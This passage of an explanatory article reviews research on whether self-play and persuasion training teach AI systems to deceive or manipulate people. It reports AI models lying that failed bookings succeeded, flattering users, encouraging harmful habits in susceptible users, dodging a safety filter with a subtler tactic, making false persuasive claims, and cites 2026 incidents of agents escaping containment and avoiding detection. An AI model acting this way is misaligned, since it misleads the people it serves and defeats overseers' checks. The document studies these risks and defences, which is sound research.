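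The judge was just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and neither could reply, so having an opponent did not help by exposing errors, which is how supporters of debate usually expect it to help. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, so much of the benefit comes from hearing both sides. But the judge became more accurate as the speakers improved only when they were trained with an opponent.

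The gain is small and comes from one task, in which short quotations can often settle the question. The judges were also language models, and earlier experiments with human debaters and judges had mixed results. Still, the result is direct evidence that self-play for persuasion need not reward deception. The protection would disappear if a developer trained a model through debate and then let it argue without an opponent.

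### Persuasion training on conversations with people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues avoided needing a simulated listener by collecting many real conversations. In their experiments, which 76,977 UK adults took part in, language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

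They then used this data to make models more persuasive in two ways. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This second method doesn't change the persuader's weights, and neither method involves self-play.

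Imitation had no significant effect on persuasion. Choosing among replies added 2.3 points to the average effect of two open models. It raised the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The researchers also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed together.

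| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among replies, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | No significant change | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training for persuasion tends to reduce accuracy. Only the first row tests this directly, and the loss there is small. The third row compares two commercial versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI did not necessarily train them to differ in persuasiveness, so other changes may explain the lower accuracy.

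Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. The most persuasive of eight instructions told the model to persuade with facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a request to be as persuasive as possible. But 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

The number of claims a model made persuaded people, probably not falsehood itself. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. However, models that make more claims also tend to get more of them wrong. The researchers estimate that a system with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average system made fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. The listener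 would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

These false claims are hard to classify. They create false beliefs in conversations that the training rewards, but a true claim would have earned the same reward, so the falsehood doesn't help the persuader the way a bluff does. The danger is that rewarding persuasion does not train the model to be accurate.

### Language models against human persuaders

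Whether training is needed depends on how persuasive ordinary models already are. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Quiz takers were paid for right answers, while persuaders tried to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. One question asked which civilisation had no written language, the Inca or the "Shiamesh", who never existed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people more often than humans with cash bonuses did, both when arguing for right answers and when arguing for wrong ones. It raised quiz takers' scores in the first case and lowered them in the second.

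Those human persuaders were ordinary online workers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with much stronger human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they discussed political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved listeners, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many points further AI moved them.

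| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The last row compares them with AI in the same experiment. By that measure, AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching. The debaters' own performance did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

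In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the first decision about donating, there was no detectable effect on a new one. The conversations took place in a paid study, between strangers and only in writing, and the software prevented people from pasting in prepared text. Experts might do better face to face or with people who already trust them.

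### The tie at human speed

The AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. To see how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to keep its messages to about the debaters' length and delayed its replies by 92 seconds on average. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

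The restriction reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it does not prove that the claims themselves made the difference, but it fits the earlier finding that more information persuades better. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

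The tie means that, at the same speed and length, general-purpose models did as well as some of the world's best debaters after coaching, although some people take it to mean that AI has no skill beyond typing fast.

### How much of this needed self-play

The AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments were six commercial models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. The researchers did not train them in persuasion. For the political issues, they told the models to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. For the donations, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a gift would achieve.

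| Experiment | Trained against | Human data | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a listener's stated opinion | Frozen language model | Pretraining; claims from human debates | No |
| Courts with different ways of reasoning | Language models following equations | Pretraining; trial records | No |
| Reward from a listener's predictions | Frozen language model | Pretraining | No |
| Adversaries in three simple games | Frozen model of human players | Records of human play | Yes |
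| Debate before a judge | Itself, with a frozen judge | Pretraining; human debates and judgements | No |
| Choosing among replies | No opponent | Pretraining; conversations with people | Yes |
| AI against expert persuaders | No persuasion training | Pretraining | Yes |

A system evidently doesn't need self-play to persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. Developers don't publish everything about how they train their models, so some of these six models may have been trained with self-play at an earlier stage. But much of their advantage came from writing long, fact-filled messages almost instantly, which a language model can do without practising against an opponent.

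The results provide much less evidence about what self-play could add. The only experiment in the table that used self-play had language models as listeners. To measure its effect on people, researchers would need to have the same model talk to human listeners before and after self-play, and check the model's claims both times.

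## Could self-play teach manipulation of people? The argument step by step

The case for thinking that self-play could teach a system to manipulate people depends on six claims:

1. The agent's reward depends on what others do.
2. False beliefs in those others sometimes raise the reward.
3. The agent is able to cause such beliefs.
4. Training finds the behaviour that causes them.
5. The behaviour also works on people.
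6. Nothing penalises it enough to stop it.

The conclusion follows only if all six steps are true of the same system, and so far the evidence for them comes from different systems. DeepRole, for example, seems to have learned through self-play to hide private information, but it couldn't use language. The language models that were more persuasive than human experts had no special training in persuasion.

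### When false beliefs pay

In a multiplayer game, each player's reward depends on what the others do, but a language model's reward may not depend on anyone else's actions. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes three kinds of reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In the first, the model reasons through problems with checkable answers. In the second, it learns to carry out tasks by using software tools and dealing with people. In the third, it earns reward for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that a model of those raters would score highly.

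The argument fails at its first step when the reward is for a checkable answer, because nobody's beliefs affect that reward. Beliefs do matter when the reward depends on a rater's approval, since a rater who wrongly believes that an answer is correct will reward it. This can happen without a game, an opponent or a copy of the model.

Whether a player benefits from creating false beliefs depends on the players' interests. A bluff can win chips in poker, but misleading a partner who shares the reward hurts both players, and cheap talk between pure opponents helps neither. Bargaining falls between these cases because the players' interests only partly conflict. Persuading real people may not require falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, and this made it no more persuasive.

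Language models can clearly cause false beliefs. In the bidding contests, commercial models made false claims in most sessions even before they revised their instructions. Because the models already had this ability, self-play is less important as an explanation for it.

### Bluffing and deceit: Park and Rovatsos

Park and colleagues argue that AI systems learn to deceive wherever deception helps them win. According to Live Science's *'Master of deception'*, their examples besides Cicero include Pluribus, which bluffs people into folding at poker, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that faked troop movements in the video game StarCraft II. Peter Park, the first author, warned that people might eventually be unable to control systems that keep getting better at deception.

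Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, disagreed in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating humans* (2024). He argued that these systems have no concept of deception and simply use every option open to them. Bluffing is within the rules of poker, and people betray each other in Diplomacy. He thought it mattered most that human players know the program may bluff them. He also doubted that an ability to deceive creates a risk of losing control of AI if developers design their systems rigorously, but he added that they currently release systems without such checks.

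The two sides agree more than they seem to about how the behaviour arises. If a system uses every option open to it, it will mislead others when that helps it succeed, which is what Park and colleagues claim. Rovatsos even concludes that designers can prevent cheating only by removing it as an option. The two sides disagree mostly about what to call the behaviour and how much it matters.

Rovatsos is right that Pluribus wronged nobody by bluffing at poker. But his defence depends on players knowing what they have agreed to, and Cicero's opponents did not know that they were playing a program. The defence applies even less to a system that misleads a customer, who hasn't agreed to play a game. Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London, responding to the same paper, put the responsibility on the people who set the goals. He asked whether the more deceptive party was the system trained to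 win at Diplomacy or the company that said it wouldn't lie to win. That is a fair question about blame, but the answer doesn't change what the system learns.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* makes a stronger claim than Park and colleagues do, concluding that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger the behaviour. The training experiments don't support "inevitably", unless "enough" means whatever amount produces deception. The red soldier in Rescue the General and the imposters in Among Us stood to gain from misleading others, yet the soldier did not learn to do so without a special bonus, and training did not significantly improve the imposters' results.

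### Does training find the behaviour?

Bengio expects such failures to become rarer. He argues that a system trained by trial and error behaves as though it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, and that larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to get it. To predict what more capable agents will do, he suggests asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. ("Seeking" is shorthand here for a mechanism, he notes, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

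On this view, self-play is one of many ways to produce a goal-seeking system, and avoiding it would not remove the problem. Bengio gives the example of flattery, which most users have met. People often give higher ratings to an answer they want to hear than to a true one. Imitating human text adds to the problem, because the people who wrote it were pursuing goals of their own.

Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses, prompted by incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their containment and tried to avoid detection. The hypotheses explain why a reward might lead to deception but not how much training it would take. The most useful evidence on the amount of training comes from an experiment in which the reward was approval.

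### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and did not learn. In each round, the model talked with the users, and the software selected the conversations that the users had rated especially well or badly. Training made the model's replies in the well-rated conversations more likely and its replies in the badly rated ones less likely. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

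The researchers chose four situations in which a good answer might get a bad rating.

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in to it | To encourage the user |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
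| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Advice that led to a pleasant experience in the short term | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model had received safety training and rarely behaved in these ways, although it did give some of the advice and tended to agree about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too. This is strong evidence that even a simple training method can produce manipulative behaviour when the reward favours it. However, in exploratory runs with longer conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse.

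The model also learned whom to manipulate. Williams and colleagues repeated the first situation with a mixed population, in which only some users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice would have pleased 98% of users, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please them all.

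In the main version, the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The result also held without these hints. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, because such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

When the researchers let the trained model reason in private before replying, which it had not done during training, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Someone checking this reasoning for bad intentions would therefore usually have found an intention to help the user.

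The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad answers, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do the same. This limitation matters less because the mixed-population result requires only that a few would.

### Does it work on people?

There is a good argument that a model that has learned to fool simulated users will still fail with real ones. Current AI systems get almost no practice at influencing people. Reading human text teaches a model to predict what people believe and do, but not what will happen if it says one thing to them instead of another. To learn that, it would need either large numbers of paid human listeners, which would be very expensive, or a cheap and accurate substitute, which may not exist. If none exists, even very advanced systems could remain socially clumsy.

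Two things could make up for the lack of practice. General intelligence might bring social skill with it, or a system might persuade people through its command of information rather than social skill. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the second possibility, because the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed. They also support the first, because a system that ties with some of the world's best debaters without special training isn't socially clumsy, at least in writing.

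Substitutes for people can also be good enough. Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries on a model of human players, and the adversaries then steered real players, though only in simple games without conversation. AI companies also have records of many conversations with users, including some in which the user changed their mind. Such records help, but perhaps not by much, since Hackenburg and colleagues got only small gains from training on real conversations.

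*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides evidence on practising with simulated people and then writing for real ones. El and Zou trained two small language models to win over an audience in three settings: selling electronics, campaigning for office and posting about the news. The title refers to a bargain in which competitors succeed at the expense of something everyone values, in this case honesty.

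For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The model then learned to imitate the message that most of them preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict their comments. The table shows this second version's results on new material. The win rate is against the untrained model. Another model, GPT-4o, identified false or misleading messages by comparing them with the source material.

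| Setting | Model | Win rate | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

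Most of the increases are small. Llama made about three more misleading sales pitches among 1,024 products. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is, because it combines some gains and harms from different models or training methods. The result also depends on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still increased. But false election messages did not increase on average, and false social media posts became less common in three of four cases.

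The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Human participants compared pitches by the trained Llama with pitches by the original and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred them 55.9% of the time. For short sales pitches, then, a simulated audience can match people's preferences closely enough to be used for training.

Training seems to have made the model's pitches more persuasive and slightly less accurate, but the experiment does not show that the falsehoods persuaded anyone. Fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, so people must have preferred most of them for some other reason, such as livelier writing.

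### Why neither experiment is self-play

Williams and colleagues trained only one side and kept the users frozen, so this was fixed-opponent training. El and Zou came closer to self-play, since a model competed with its own messages. But both competitors were sellers, and the buyers, the people a false claim would mislead, never learned.

| Experiment | Trained against | Human data | Tested on people |
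|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Frozen language models as users | Pretraining on human text | No |
| El and Zou | Its own competing messages, with a frozen audience | Pretraining; product descriptions, biographies and news stories | Sales pitches only |

The difference matters because lying can stop earning reward when the listener also learns. If a booking assistant lied to a copy of itself about failed bookings, and the copy lost reward whenever it had no ticket, the copy would learn to ask for proof. But the simulated users never discovered that they had no ticket. The simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches, so they could not know that the claim about silicone was made up.

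These experiments are therefore weak evidence about self-play, but they show that a developer can't avoid the danger just by choosing another method. They also show that a developer should ask of any training method, including self-play, whether the listener ever learns that it believed something false and whether it loses anything as a result.

Competition between speakers does not provide this protection by itself. It probably helped the frozen judge in the debate experiment because the debaters had to defend opposite answers. El and Zou's sellers both promoted the same product, so neither had a reason to tell the truth about it, and neither saw the other's pitch.

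### Does anything penalise it?

Outside a training run, people can check claims, warn others and stop dealing with a liar. El and Zou note that real users might punish made-up claims that the simulated audience in their study could not detect. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive sales practices. Rovatsos argues for outlawing malicious deception by AI and for requiring that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not it can fool them. Companies also set their own limits. OpenAI's software blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election material, but did not similarly restrict sales or social media material.

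Penalties of this kind work only on deception that someone notices. Williams and colleagues found it difficult to stop the harmful behaviour during training. They first mixed in examples of safe behaviour, but the model still learned to encourage harmful habits, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did better on standard safety tests, which made it look safer even though the problem remained.

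They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those in which the model had behaved badly. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. The user would soon have discovered the lie. The new tactic was harder to detect, because a user who changed their mind would never find out that the booking had failed.

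### Removing the reason to deceive

A developer can try to remove the incentive for deception instead of catching deception after it appears. This requires a definition precise enough for software to apply. The computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies this definition to small games and explains how to test for intention without looking inside the agent. The test is whether the agent would behave differently if a particular result were certain to happen anyway. If so, it was behaving that way to bring about that result.

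In one example, a defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and only the defender knows which. It can defend its position or retreat, and an attacker then decides whether to attack. The attacker's best policy is to attack only if the defender retreats. Suppose a weak defender gains 2 points if nobody attacks and 1 point for retreating, because retreating suits a weak side better.

| Weak defender's choice | Attacker attacks only after a retreat | Attacker never attacks |
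|---|---|---|
| Retreat (honest) | 1 | 3 |
| Defend (bluff) | 2 | 2 |

In the real game, the weak defender bluffs because bluffing earns it 2 instead of 1. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would retreat and earn 3. So the bluff is meant to prevent an attack by making the attacker believe the defender is strong.

The test also suggests a remedy, which is to calculate the defender's reward during training as though the attacker's decision did not depend on the signal, as in the right-hand column. Bluffing then no longer increases the defender's reward, so the defender learns to be honest. This method stopped the deception in two simple games. A monitor that replaced deceptive policies with a safe one also stopped it, and usually reduced the agent's reward by less.

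Honesty lowers the weak defender's score against a real attacker from 2 points to 1. The method is also much harder to apply to conversation than to the game, where the designers know exactly which influence to ignore. A language model affects its users almost entirely through what they come to believe, so a reward that ignored this influence would also remove the incentive to tell them anything useful.

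### A listener that notices something is wrong

Alon and colleagues try to protect the listener even if it can't work out what the deceiver is doing. They list four conditions for deception. It must benefit the deceiver, give the victim a false belief, and lead the victim to act on that belief against its own interests. The deceiver must also reason more deeply about the victim than the victim can about the deceiver. Two identical copies reason equally deeply, so by this definition they cannot deceive each other in self-play. The same system might still reason more deeply about a person than that person can about it.

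The main example is a 12-round repeated ultimatum game. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender: those that bargain, and those that make random offers. Rejecting a low offer can push a bargaining sender to offer more, but it doesn't influence a random one, so the receiver does best to accept anything a random sender offers. A deeper-thinking sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer that a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. In simulations, such senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected them to.

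The defence adds two checks that don't require the receiver to understand the trick:

1. The receiver simulates offers from each kind of sender it knows and compares them with the real ones. In one version, it runs both through an ordinary file-compression program. A sender that repeats the same low offer produces a sequence that compresses more than random offers would.
2. It checks whether its total earnings fall within the range it would expect from that kind of sender.

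If the sender fails these checks for every kind of sender the receiver knows, the receiver rejects all further offers, and both players get nothing for the rest of the game. The sender knows this in advance, so in simulations it still pretended to be random but had to vary its offers and pay the receiver more, which narrowed the gap between their incomes. Alon and colleagues got similar results in a zero-sum game, where the receiver's fallback was to play as though the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the receiver.

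A narrower gap does not always leave the receiver better off. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two checks, with 50 simulations of each. With strict checks, the receiver mistook random senders for deceivers and lost money by rejecting their harmless offers. Against one type of deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's income by more than half compared with having no defence. Another type made worthwhile offers only when the checks were lenient.

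The receiver in these simulations also had advantages that a person would lack. It had an exact model of every ordinary sender and could count its earnings after each round. Someone who takes bad advice from a chatbot may not know what good advice would have earned them, so they may never learn that anything went wrong.
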